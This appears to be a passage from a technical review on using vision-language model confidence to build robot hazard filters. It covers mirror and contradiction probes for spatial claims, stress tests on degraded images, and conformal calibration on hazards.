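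The AUROC was 0.674 for BLIP-2 and 0.583 for CLIP, compared with about 0.50 for the prompt-based score. The sample was small, so the 95% interval for BLIP-2 runs from roughly 0.61 to 0.73. Removing token probability lowered the AUROC only to 0.668. To be right 80% of the time, the system could keep only 38 of the 312 answers. The paper's abstract gives a better trade-off between precision and the share of relations kept than its results show, so the results are the safer guide.

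The fit between the VLM's answer and the bounding boxes was no better than chance by itself, with an AUROC of 0.493. One reason is that the rule allows only one relation per pair of objects. In one of the paper's examples, the caption describes a cat above a toilet, the VLM answered "left" and the boxes gave "right". The system correctly rejected the VLM's answer, but the rule also missed the relation in the caption.

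BLIP-2 (2023) and CLIP (2021) were each right only about half the time, so the test doesn't show how well the method would detect the rarer errors of a current model.

### Mirroring the image

Xu and colleagues test left/right claims by changing the picture. Their method, BCEA (Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition), computes the average log-probability of the words in a claim, first with the original image and then with its mirror image. If $\ell$ is that average, the score for claim $c$ is

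$$s = \ell(c, \text{image}) - \ell(c, \text{mirrored image})$$

If the cup is left of the laptop, mirroring the picture makes the claim "The cup is left of the laptop" false, so its probability should fall and $s$ should be positive. The claim "The cup is right of the laptop" becomes true, so its probability should rise and $s$ should be negative. With LLaVA-1.5, this score separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.765, up from 0.574 with the black image.

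The mirror score doesn't always beat confidence. Liu, Qiu and colleagues adapted it to Qwen3-VL-8B and used it to find false affirmations about left and right. Its AUROC was 0.77 on What'sUp, compared with 0.70 for confidence, but 0.69 on VSR, compared with 0.78 for confidence. The VSR labels may be part of the reason. Annotators marked a left/right caption true if it held from either the viewer's side or the object's own side, so a plant can be both left and right of a bench, and mirroring then doesn't change the label. A robot's question should name the viewpoint, for example "as seen in the picture".

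Some models also give higher scores to natural-looking images regardless of the caption, which can distort a mirror test. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) found that one image-text similarity model had the same mirror score, 0.350, for the correct caption and its opposite. Running the test on both captions and subtracting one score from the other cancels this bias.

Turning the picture upside down didn't provide a similar test for "above" and "below". The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and Xu and colleagues suggest that inverted scenes are too unlike the training images for the probabilities to mean much. "Above" is the relation that matters most for a filter that must keep a cup out of the space above a laptop.

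Newer models should respond to mirroring at least as clearly. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the codes that tell the image encoder where each patch lies, without changing the pixels. On 84–93% of left/right questions, three models from the Qwen and InternVL families gave the same answer as they did for a mirrored picture, although other disturbances of the codes also changed many answers. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. Asking again with the objects swapped would expose these errors. It also lowers the scores of apparently strong models. In *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), one model answered 88.85% of What'sUp questions correctly, but got both the original and the swapped question right in only 81.03% of cases.

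BCEA adds conformal control, which uses labelled cases to set the acceptance threshold so that the error rate among accepted claims stays below a chosen limit. Xu and colleagues show that an extra look at the image breaks this guarantee if the threshold comes from scores computed without that look. With such a threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits. Recomputing the threshold with the extra look included restored the guarantee. They tested the guarantee on claims that an object is present, not on spatial relations, so nobody has yet measured how many left/right claims it would let a robot accept.

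### From photographs to robot constraints

The contradiction probe works for "above" in principle, since "below" excludes it. But a photograph can't fully answer the safety filter's question of whether a cup is above a laptop. A cup standing behind the laptop appears higher in the picture, and a model that confuses height with distance may call it "above". A depth camera resolves this by measuring positions in three dimensions. SpatialTrust's principle of checking answers against measured positions therefore suits a robot better than its use of two-dimensional boxes suggests.

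In this case, RECAP's main measure also counts false alarms instead of misses, which are more serious. On What'sUp, among accepted answers, the share of true claims that the model denied rose with RECAP from 2.4% to 2.8% for Qwen and from 1.8% to 4.0% for LLaVA. An engineer should set separate cut-offs for the two answers.

"Inside" gave one of the best results. For LLaVA on VSR statements about containment, the AUROC for detecting false affirmations rose from 0.59 to 0.89. However, RECAP uses "contains" as the contradiction, which mainly detects swapped roles. If a robot asks whether a metal cup is inside a microwave, the likely mistake is answering yes when the cup is in front of the open door. Hardly any model would say that the cup contains the microwave, so that probe would reveal little. "Is the cup outside the microwave?" would be a better counter-question, though RECAP hasn't tested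 it.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues don't test "near" by asking about a contradictory relation, because whether "near" and "far" exclude each other depends on scale and context, so their system falls back on plain confidence. Imran and Lee's detector rule can't confirm "near" either, since it outputs only four directions. A robot should instead measure the distance and compare it with a limit the designer sets for each hazard, such as half a metre from a candle.

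Thresholds don't transfer safely between sets of photographs, let alone to a robot. When Liu, Qiu and colleagues applied their frozen thresholds to a third benchmark, they accepted 74.6% of Qwen's answers and 86.0% of InternVL's, instead of the intended 80%. VSR, like several hazard benchmarks, leaves out captions on which too many annotators disagreed.

Results on robot images are mixed. In *EmbodimentSemantic*, Jaber, Refinath and colleagues (2026) had open and commercial VLMs list the relations between objects, such as "on top of" and "inside", in views from simulated robot arms. The models often gave plausible relations but struggled with those that depended on depth or viewpoint. *SkillWrapper* (2025) used a VLM to judge whether simple conditions held in camera images of real robots at work. Its answers were right 86.7% of the time on one robot and 98.5% on another, but these figures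 cover only 11 and 13 conditions. Neither study tested a confidence signal. The contradiction probe needs testing on labelled frames from the robot's own camera, with the opposite of each constraint written out in advance.

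## Testing the signal on poor images and fine detail

Most of the results so far come from clear images. A robot's camera also takes images in dim rooms, through a smeared lens or while the arm is moving, and the software often compresses them before sending them to the VLM. A signal that ranks answers well on clear images can fail on poor ones. The engineer can test for this in advance by degrading the robot's own images and checking whether confidence falls when accuracy does.

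### How to run the stress test

The test needs labelled frames from the robot's own camera, including staged hazards, since unsafe frames are as rare in ordinary recordings as in the navigation data of Farooq and colleagues. A program makes several copies of each frame, each more degraded than the last, and asks the VLM the same closed question about every copy. Ferdous chose these settings to imitate the faults of phone cameras:

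| Fault | What the program does | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | Multiplies brightness, adds noise | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Glare | Multiplies brightness | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Compression | Saves as JPEG at this quality | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Motion blur | Blurs sideways by this radius | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Low resolution | Shrinks to this fraction, then enlarges | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
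| Tilt | Rotates by this many degrees | 5 | 12 | 20 |

A robot arm also needs cropped copies, because the arm itself often blocks part of the view.

For each setting, the engineer calculates accuracy on hazards and on safe scenes, average confidence, error-detection AUROC, and the share of wrong answers above the robot's confidence cut-off. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.60 while average confidence falls only from 0.93 to 0.91, the signal does not reflect the loss of accuracy. The option probabilities are worth storing along with the answers because a model can keep the same answer while that answer's probability drops, as Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*.

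Testing confidence on poor images requires degradation strong enough to make the model fail. Fauzan and Surya calculated that the five standard fog levels in a common benchmark correspond to a visibility of 55 to 110 metres. At those levels, the five small models they tested stayed within 5 percentage points of their clear-image accuracy, so testing only that range would have made them look robust. In thicker fog, accuracy on a four-option question fell to chance by about 4 metres of visibility. At 2 metres, the four models that had been confident on clear images still gave their chosen option an average probability of 0.68 to 0.84. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC of token probability was 0.98 at 62 metres, 0.89 at 16 metres and 0.53 at 2 metres.

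The test should therefore include some images that a person couldn't judge either. Confidence should be low on these, so they show whether the signal drops when an image doesn't show enough to judge the hazard.

### Small open models in low light

Ferdous ran this kind of test in July 2026 on two open models with about 2 billion parameters each, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models had to identify which of four dishes a photograph showed. The images were either clear or had one of six faults at one of three strengths, which made 19 conditions. Each model answered 100 items per condition, for 3,800 predictions in total. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B.

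| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe compression | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Severe motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Medium low light | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Token probability had an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 17 conditions where the model made any errors. Many of those AUROCs are based on only one or two errors, but in the seven conditions with five to thirteen errors, AUROC was still 0.85 to 0.97. The advantage over stated confidence is therefore probably real.

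In severe low light, accuracy fell by 0.77, to below the 0.25 expected from guessing, while average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and average token probability by 0.06. SmolVLM also failed in severe low light, with an accuracy of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.54 for token probability. Its stated confidence could not be compared because it almost never gave a readable number.

The size of the low-light collapse is uncertain. In a follow-up a day later, Ferdous tested the same Qwen2-VL-2B on the same kind of questions and measured an accuracy of 0.60 in severe low light, not 0.22. The follow-up accepts a bare reply such as "Beignets", without a confidence number, which the earlier scoring may have marked wrong. But only about 20 of the 1,900 follow-up replies lacked a readable number, too few to explain a gap of 38 answers in one condition. In both studies, low light was the worst fault and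 stated confidence was a poor guide to errors.

Recalibration on clear images made calibration worse on dark ones. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5 to the stated confidence, which raises 0.90 to about 0.99. That cut the ECE on clear images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. An engineer who expects dark images should include them in the labelled cases used for recalibration.

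The follow-up also tested a fixed cut-off on token probability, which is closer to what a robot would use. Ferdous set the cut-off to accept 90% of answers on clear images, then applied it unchanged to degraded ones. Both models in the table ran in 4-bit versions, which store the weights at low precision to save memory.

| Model | Condition | Answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Wrong answers accepted, out of all |
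|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Clear | 90% | 0.98 | 2% |
| 2B | Severe glare | 65% | 0.82 | 12% |
| 2B | Severe low light | 48% | 0.88 | 6% |
| 7B | Clear | 90% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 7B | Severe glare | 44% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 7B | Severe low light | 39% | 1.00 | 0% |

The larger model had fewer accepted answers on bad images, and none of them were wrong, which is the behavior a robot needs. But only 39 of its answers were accepted in low light, so the true error rate among accepted answers there could still be as high as 7%. Storing the weights at low precision also weakened the confidence signal more than it reduced accuracy. For the 2B model, average accuracy fell only from 0.904 to 0.888, but the average AUROC of token probability fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The engineer should therefore test the exact compressed version that will run on the robot.

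All of this evidence comes from one author, who used one family of food photographs and artificial degradation, and none of it covers hazards or the positions of objects. Other models behave differently. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the token probability of Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at about 0.999 on a standard set of questions about photographs, so it is useless for ranking. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter driving model had a fairly low ECE on corrupted images, but its error detection was close to chance.

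### Closed models on corrupted images

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (*Know What You do Not Know*, 2025) ran an earlier test on GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They added noise, blur or JPEG compression to the images at five strengths and collected more than 3,700 answers. They could measure only stated confidence because they had no access to token probabilities.

Accuracy fell as the images got worse, but confidence didn't fall at the same pace. In one example, GPT-4V correctly answered that a sheep had a tag on its ear, with 95% confidence. With noise added to the image, it answered that nothing was unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. On the harder questions, ECE rose steadily with the strength of each of the three kinds of corruption.

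Refusals complicate the results because Borszukovszki and colleagues left them out of the accuracy and confidence figures. A model that declines the hardest images will therefore look better calibrated on the rest. GPT-4V refused more often than the others on the hard questions and also had the lowest ECE. For a robot, a refusal is useful as long as the software responds by holding still. The models have all been superseded, and the sets contained only 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks. Even so, the closed and open models had the same fault in stated confidence.

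### Answers that don't depend on the picture

A VLM can also answer confidently without using the image, even when the image is clear. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models readily produce detailed descriptions of images that nobody supplied, and score very well on visual benchmarks without any image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of those models answered three quarters of the questions correctly without images. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image.

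A simple check is to replace the picture with a plain grey one of the same size and ask again. If the model answers "No" to "Is the cup above the laptop?" with probability 0.95 for the original and 0.94 for the grey image, its answer barely depends on the picture. That is a fault when the question is about where the cup is, but not when general knowledge is enough. If the prompt mentions a cup of water and a laptop, the model should still judge that water near electronics is dangerous without seeing them. The prompt should stay the same and not mention that the image is blank, because Asadi found that models scored much lower when told to guess without an image.

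The check also shows the model's default answer. Fauzan and Surya's models answered "No" to almost every yes/no question about grey images, as they had in thick fog. For four of the five models, the average probability of the chosen answer was between 0.92 and 1.00. If the question is "Is this movement safe?", "No" is the cautious default, but the engineer needs to confirm that the model in use has it. Checking image quality before the query protects more directly, and Ferdous recommends it, as do Fauzan and Surya.

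A harder version of the test substitutes a picture of a different table, as a robot would receive if its camera feed froze. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained models to refuse when the evidence was missing. The trained models stopped answering when the image was blank, but they still answered for some wrong images of the right kind and refused some valid images.

A blank image shows whether the picture matters, but not whether the right part of it does. Zhang's test of blurring only the relevant region fills this gap. It scores the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for answer probabilities $p_k$ before and $p'_k$ after the blur is

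$$\text{VSI} = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

If blurring the cup lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.88, this visual sensitivity index is 0.002. If the probability falls to 0.50, the index is 0.37. Zhang counted values below 0.05 as insensitive. Across six VLMs and three sets of questions, 40% to 97% of cases were insensitive. In a smaller test on Qwen3-VL-8B, 42% of cases were insensitive to blurring the relevant region, but only 6% to blurring the whole image. A test that blanks the whole picture would therefore miss many answers that depend on the surroundings rather than the object being judged.

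The image encoders' output contained information about the blur, but this had little effect on the models' answers. On insensitive cases, a simple classifier applied to each model's encoder output distinguished blurred images from clear ones 72–79% of the time, yet the model's top answer changed in only 2–11% of these cases.

Zhang then took the least sensitive fifth of cases and counted the answers that were wrong but had above-median token probability for that model. These answers made up 25–30% of the cases on HallusionBench, which uses misleading figures and charts, 10–25% on MMVP, which tests simple visual details, and 5–15% on POPE, which asks whether an object is present. These shares are less alarming given the models' overall error rates on the three benchmarks, which were 26–58%, 25–49% and 11–26%, because about half of all errors would have above-median confidence if confidence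 were unrelated to correctness. The figures are better evidence that token probability is a poor guide in these cases than that insensitive answers are unusually often wrong.

Low sensitivity is therefore an imperfect warning that an answer is wrong. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of answers were wrong, compared with none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP the pattern reversed, with errors in 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive. Token probability alone was the best signal in 10 of the 18 pairings of model and question set, and a combination that included the blur measure was best in 7. An engineer could add the blur measure to token probability where it helps on labelled hazards, but this requires another query and an object detector to find the region.

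### Small gaps and contact

Some hazards depend on details that are small even in a good picture, such as whether a pan is touching a cable or whether the gripper has closed on a glass. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested a closely related judgment, whether a robot manipulation attempt had succeeded. They ran thirteen VLM-based detectors on 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve real and two simulated. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures recognised and the share of successes recognised, for which guessing gives 0.5.

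The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. Five of the thirteen were fine-tuned to detect robot failures, and all five scored below the general models they were built from. Detectors did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On assembly tasks that depended on contact, they averaged 0.52 and the best scored 0.60. That set has only 124 attempts, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

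Navasardyan and colleagues recorded verdicts but not confidence, so their results can't show whether wrong answers came with lower confidence. Such a pattern would be surprising on the contact tasks. Because these tasks have two options, if confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, an engineer could reverse the low-confidence answers and score far above 0.5, which is unlikely for a model that does little better than guess.

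The mistakes also seem to lean in the dangerous direction. In one case, grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, but two other views showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one open model and found that it often mentioned a doubt before concluding that the attempt had succeeded, though they describe this as an informal reading of a small share of the errors. The equivalent in a hazard judgment would be reasoning that mentions the pan might be touching the cable, followed by the answer "safe".

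Cropping the image to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. On the contact tasks, the score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. In a variant with Gemma-4-31B as the judge, blacking out everything outside the region worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop worked less well. The gain seems to come from removing distractions rather than adding detail.

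Image resolution also limits how small a gap a VLM can detect. If a table 1.2 metres wide fills an image 448 pixels across, each pixel covers 2.7 millimetres, so a 5-millimetre gap is less than two pixels wide. An engineer can find the practical limit by photographing the cup at 50, 20, 10, 5 and 0 millimetres above the laptop lid, from several angles, and asking the VLM whether they touch. If accuracy falls to chance at 10 millimetres while confidence stays at 0.9, no confidence cut-off will protect the laptop at that distance. The VLM can still identify the laptop as something to keep water away from, but the depth camera should measure clearance and a force sensor should detect contact.

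## Turning a confidence signal into a conformal score

A robot that receives a confidence signal still needs a cut-off for acting on it. An engineer can pick one by hand, but that gives no guarantee about how many hazards the robot will miss. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off from labelled cases and guarantees a limit on the error rate.

### Split conformal prediction

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. The method takes $n$ labelled calibration cases and an error rate $\alpha$ that the engineer chooses.

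1. Define a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$ that is high when answer $y$ fits input $x$ badly. For a closed question, the usual score is one minus the normalised probability of the answer.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer in each calibration case.
3. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up.
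4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$. These answers form the prediction set.

The guarantee is that the set contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The coverage guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores. The set contains the correct answer when that rank is at most $k$, which has probability $k/(n+1)$. This is at least $1-\alpha$ because $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. Ties can only raise the probability.

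If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no $k$-th smallest score. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) then sets the threshold to infinity, so the set contains every answer and gives the robot no information. Avoiding this requires $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$, which means at least 9 cases for $\alpha = 0.1$, 19 for 0.05 and 99 for 0.01.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer has only one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, about one calibration set in twenty gives a true coverage below 77% if the set has 19 cases, below 85% if it has 100, and below 88% if it has 1,000.

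Exchangeability holds if the engineer draws labelled scenes at random from the robot's own work and the new scene comes from the same work. It fails if the robot moves to a darker kitchen or the provider updates the model. Deleting disputed scenes from the calibration set also breaks it, because the robot will still encounter them.

A conformal score can involve chance, such as the share of ten samples that give a particular answer. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) shows that coverage still holds if the random part of every score comes from the same independent process. The robot therefore has to use the same number of samples, temperature and wordings that the engineer used for calibration.

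### Calibrating on true hazards

Ordinary calibration pools safe and unsafe cases, so its guarantee covers the mixture. Only 4% of Farooq and colleagues' navigation frames were unsafe, so a system that always returned {safe} would be right on 96% of them, meeting a 90% target while missing every hazard.

The remedy is to calibrate on true hazards only. The score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the normalised probability of "unsafe", and the threshold comes from the labelled hazards alone. The filter flags a scene as unsafe if its score is at most $\hat q$. The same argument about ranks, applied to hazards, gives

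$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{hazard}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

so $\alpha$ is now an upper limit on the miss rate. An engineer can calibrate "safe" separately on safe scenes in the same way. If both answers remain in the set, the robot can call a person.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used hazard-only calibration for a driver warning system and for a robot that predicts failed grasps. They point out that the share of hazards in the data doesn't matter. An engineer can therefore stage as many spills as the budget allows without invalidating the guarantee, provided the staged hazards resemble the real ones.

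The engineer still needs safe scenes to measure false alarms, which the guarantee doesn't limit, and can also use them to improve the score. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) built a warning system for a simulated quadcopter from 25 unsafe flights and a varying number of safe ones. Using both kinds of flight kept the error guarantee and gave fewer false alarms than using either kind alone.

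The frames of one trip aren't independent, so they can't count as separate calibration cases. Feliren and colleagues treat a whole navigation episode as one case and give it the worst score of any step. When episodes from the same pool were split at random, average episode coverage was within 0.0017 of the target, but coverage was lower when the test buildings were new. A spill warning only has to come once, before the spill, so the natural score for a hazardous trip is the lowest $1-p$ among the frames that leave time to stop. A safe trip counts as a false alarm if any frame triggers the warning.

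### An example with 19 hazards

Suppose an engineer has 19 labelled scenes in which moving the cup is unsafe and chooses $\alpha = 0.1$. Then $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, and the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is the second largest. If the two lowest values of $p$ among these scenes are 0.02 and 0.08, the two largest scores are 0.98 and 0.92, so $\hat q = 0.92$. The filter flags every scene where the model gives "unsafe" a probability of at least 0.08, including many that the model would call safe. It catches 18 of the 19 calibration hazards, and the chance of catching a new one is 18/20, or 90%.

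Suppose the interface doesn't expose log-probabilities, and the engineer replaces $p$ with the share of "unsafe" answers in ten samples. If those two hazards get no "unsafe" answers, both have a score of 1, and the 18th smallest score is 1. No scene can score higher than 1, so the filter flags every scene, including an empty table.

When two hazards have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, both get zero votes in ten samples at temperature 1 about 35% of the time. With top-p sampling at 0.9, both always get zero votes, because that setting discards an option when the alternative has a probability above 0.9.

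The cause here is a coarse score. If the model gives a hazardous scene a 0.08 probability of hazard and a safe scene 0.001, both get zero votes, and so tie, about 43% of the time. Reading the log-probabilities separates them, as does taking 100 samples, which gives the hazardous scene at least one vote more than 99.9% of the time. Adding an imaginary vote for each option doesn't help, because it moves every zero-vote scene to the same new value.

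Randomised tie-breaking is a partial remedy. Luo and colleagues place a new case at random among the calibration cases it ties with. In the example, a zero-vote scene ties with two hazards, so it takes rank 18, 19 or 20 with equal chance, and the filter flags it only at rank 18. If 80% of safe scenes get zero votes, the false-alarm rate drops from 100% to about 47%, and the catch rate for hazards returns to exactly 90%. However, the filter now chooses at random which zero-vote scenes to flag. A robot should also make the draw once per scene, because repeating it for every frame would soon flag every zero-vote scene.

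Neither method helps when the model is confident that a hazard is safe. Suppose it mistakes two full cups for empty ones and gives "unsafe" probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001, while ordinary safe scenes get about 0.001. The scores are fine-grained, but the threshold is 0.9996 and the filter flags nearly every safe scene. Collecting more hazards doesn't help if the model confidently misses more than a share $\alpha$ of them. The engineer has to accept a higher miss rate or find a signal that separates these hazards from safe scenes, such as a second camera angle.

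Calibrating on too few hazards has a similar effect, however good the model is. Luo and colleagues prove that, with $n$ hazards and a target miss rate of $\alpha$, a warning rule based only on the order of the scores must flag at least a share $1 - (n+1)\alpha$ of safe cases. With 19 hazards and a target miss rate of 1%, that share is 80%. They found that about $1.5/\alpha - 1$ hazards were enough in practice, or 29 for a 5% miss rate.

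Those 29 hazards also support a firmer statement at $\alpha = 0.1$. If the engineer sets the threshold at the largest of the 29 scores, the chance that the true catch rate is below 90% is $0.9^{29}$, or just under 5%.

### Any score gives coverage

The argument about ranks holds whatever the score means, so a useless score has the same guarantee as an excellent one. Luo and colleagues tested this on the grasping robot. With the model's predicted probability of success as the score and a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of good ones. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%, because random flagging has to flag 95% of all grasps to catch 95% of failures.

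What distinguishes the signals is therefore how many safe scenes the filter flags. Let $F_H(t)$ be the share of hazards with a score of at most $t$, and $F_S(t)$ the same share for safe scenes. With many calibration hazards, the threshold settles where $F_H(t) = 1-\alpha$, and the false-alarm rate is

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = F_S\big(F_H^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)$$

Plotting $F_H(t)$ against $F_S(t)$ for every $t$ gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for telling hazards from safe scenes. The false-alarm rate is the horizontal coordinate of the point where the filter catches a share $1-\alpha$ of hazards.

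ECE is a poor guide to that point. Suppose a signal gives every hazard a probability of 0.02 and every safe scene 0.01. If half the scenes are hazards, the signal is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values catches every hazard with no false alarms. A signal that gives every scene 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on the same test, but it could catch the hazards only by flagging every scene.

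Even signals with the same area under this ROC curve can flag very different shares of safe scenes when catching the same share of hazards. Suppose one signal ranks 85% of hazards above every safe scene and the other 15% below every safe scene. A second signal gives every hazard and 30% of safe scenes the same value, and ranks the other 70% of safe scenes lower. Both have an area of 0.85. To catch 90% of hazards, a filter using the first signal must flag every safe scene, but one using the second flags only 30% of them.

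This area also differs from the error-detection AUROC in most of the studies above, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An engineer choosing a score for a filter should directly compute the false-alarm rate at the required catch rate.

### When recalibration changes nothing

With hazard-only calibration, a strictly increasing recalibration leaves the flagged scenes exactly as they were. Let $g$ be the recalibration function, so that the new probability of "unsafe" is $g(p)$. The new score is

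$$s' = 1 - g(p) = 1 - g(1 - s) = f(s)$$

where $f$ is also strictly increasing. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the fact that completes the proof, which is that an increasing function keeps the order of a list, so the $k$-th smallest of the new scores is $f$ of the $k$-th smallest old one. The new threshold is therefore $f(\hat q)$, and $f(s) \le f(\hat q)$ exactly when $s \le \hat q$.

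In the example with 19 hazards, the filter flagged scenes with $p \ge 0.08$. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ turns 0.08 into 0.23, so the filter flags the same scenes at the new threshold. Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change which scenes are flagged either. Using labels for recalibration therefore doesn't improve the filter. Recalibration is still worthwhile if the robot also weighs the chance of ruin against the drawbacks of a detour, because a conformal threshold doesn't provide that probability.

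The result does not hold for a function with flat stretches, such as rounding to the nearest 0.1, which creates ties and can add false alarms but not remove them. It also does not hold for a recalibration that uses a second input, such as the image-based score of Byun and colleagues. Such a recalibration can change the order of the scenes and so improve the filter, but the engineer must fit it on different cases from those that set the threshold.

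Pooled calibration is another exception because it can change the order of the scores. A hazard at $p = 0.4$ has a score of 0.6, and a safe scene at $p = 0.5$ has a score of 0.5. If a Platt fit adds 1 to the log-odds of "unsafe", the probabilities become 0.64 and 0.73. The hazard's score falls to 0.36 and the safe scene's rises to 0.73, which reverses their order and can change the threshold and the sets. With two options, temperature scaling alone preserves the order because it treats both answers symmetrically.

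With three or more options, temperature scaling can change the sets even under hazard-only calibration. Suppose one scene has probabilities of 0.40 for "unsafe", 0.60 for "safe" and 0 for "potentially unsafe", and another has 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. With $T = 0.5$, the probability of "unsafe" becomes 0.31 in the first scene and 0.39 in the second, so the second now ranks as more dangerous. An engineer can avoid this by normalising first and then applying an increasing function to the probability of "unsafe" alone.

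### Scores for three or more options

The score $1 - p(y)$ has several names, including LAC and THR. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, it gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) are meant to correct this uneven coverage. The APS score adds up the probabilities of the options from the most likely down to the answer being scored. If "safe" has 0.50, "potentially unsafe" 0.30 and "unsafe" 0.20, the scores are 0.50, 0.80 and 1.00. A regularised version, RAPS, adds a penalty for low ranks to keep the sets small. With a penalty of 0.1 for each place below second, "unsafe" would score 1.10.

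APS is a poor choice for a yes/no hazard question. With two options, any hazard the model classifies as safe scores exactly 1, because the sum includes both probabilities. Two such hazards among 19 raise the threshold to 1, and the filter then flags everything, as it did with zero votes. The usual remedy is to randomise the score, but the plain score $1-p$ distinguishes a hazard at 0.45 from one at 0.01 without randomisation.

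All these scores depend on normalised probabilities, which can be high even for images unlike anything in the training data. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two images with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998, where the classifier was right on one and badly wrong on the other. The negative free energy, which is computed from the network's raw outputs before normalisation, was 32.5 for the first image and 14.1 for the second. The paper's method multiplies each score by an increasing function of this quantity, which is equivalent to giving each image its own threshold. Unfamiliar images get larger sets, so a hazard filter built this way would flag them more readily. However, the method needs the raw outputs, which can't be recovered from a commercial interface's log-probabilities because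 normalisation removes their overall level.

Free text is harder because a set can contain only answers that the program has scored. *COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that scores sampled answers by how often they appear. On general-knowledge questions, its coverage stayed near 65% whether the target was 68% or 75%, because often none of the samples was correct. The paper's own method adds the correct answer to the candidates before scoring them, which restores coverage on a benchmark, but a robot has no correct answer to add. A closed question avoids the problem because the program can score "unsafe" even if it never appears in a sample.

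### How robot systems have used conformal scores

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. KnowNo uses option-token probabilities. A language model receives a text description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, for a step not on the list, and asks the model to choose. The score is one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct letter. If the prediction set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose from the set.

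They calibrated on 400 cases and made the threshold stricter than the standard formula requires, so that coverage would reach the target for 99% of calibration sets instead of only on average. On a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the chosen plan was right 87% of the time and the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. A baseline that added up uncalibrated probabilities until they passed a cut-off needed help in 81% of trials to reach the same success rate. Without help, the plan was right 62% of the time.

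A test with GPT-3.5 shows that a worse score makes the robot ask for help more often. The model was biased toward the letters D and E, yet it reached 87% success because the robot asked for help in 86% of cases. Another test used the share of votes across 20 randomised prompts as the score, without conformal calibration. In some scenarios the correct option got no votes, and beyond a certain point asking for help more often no longer raised the success rate.

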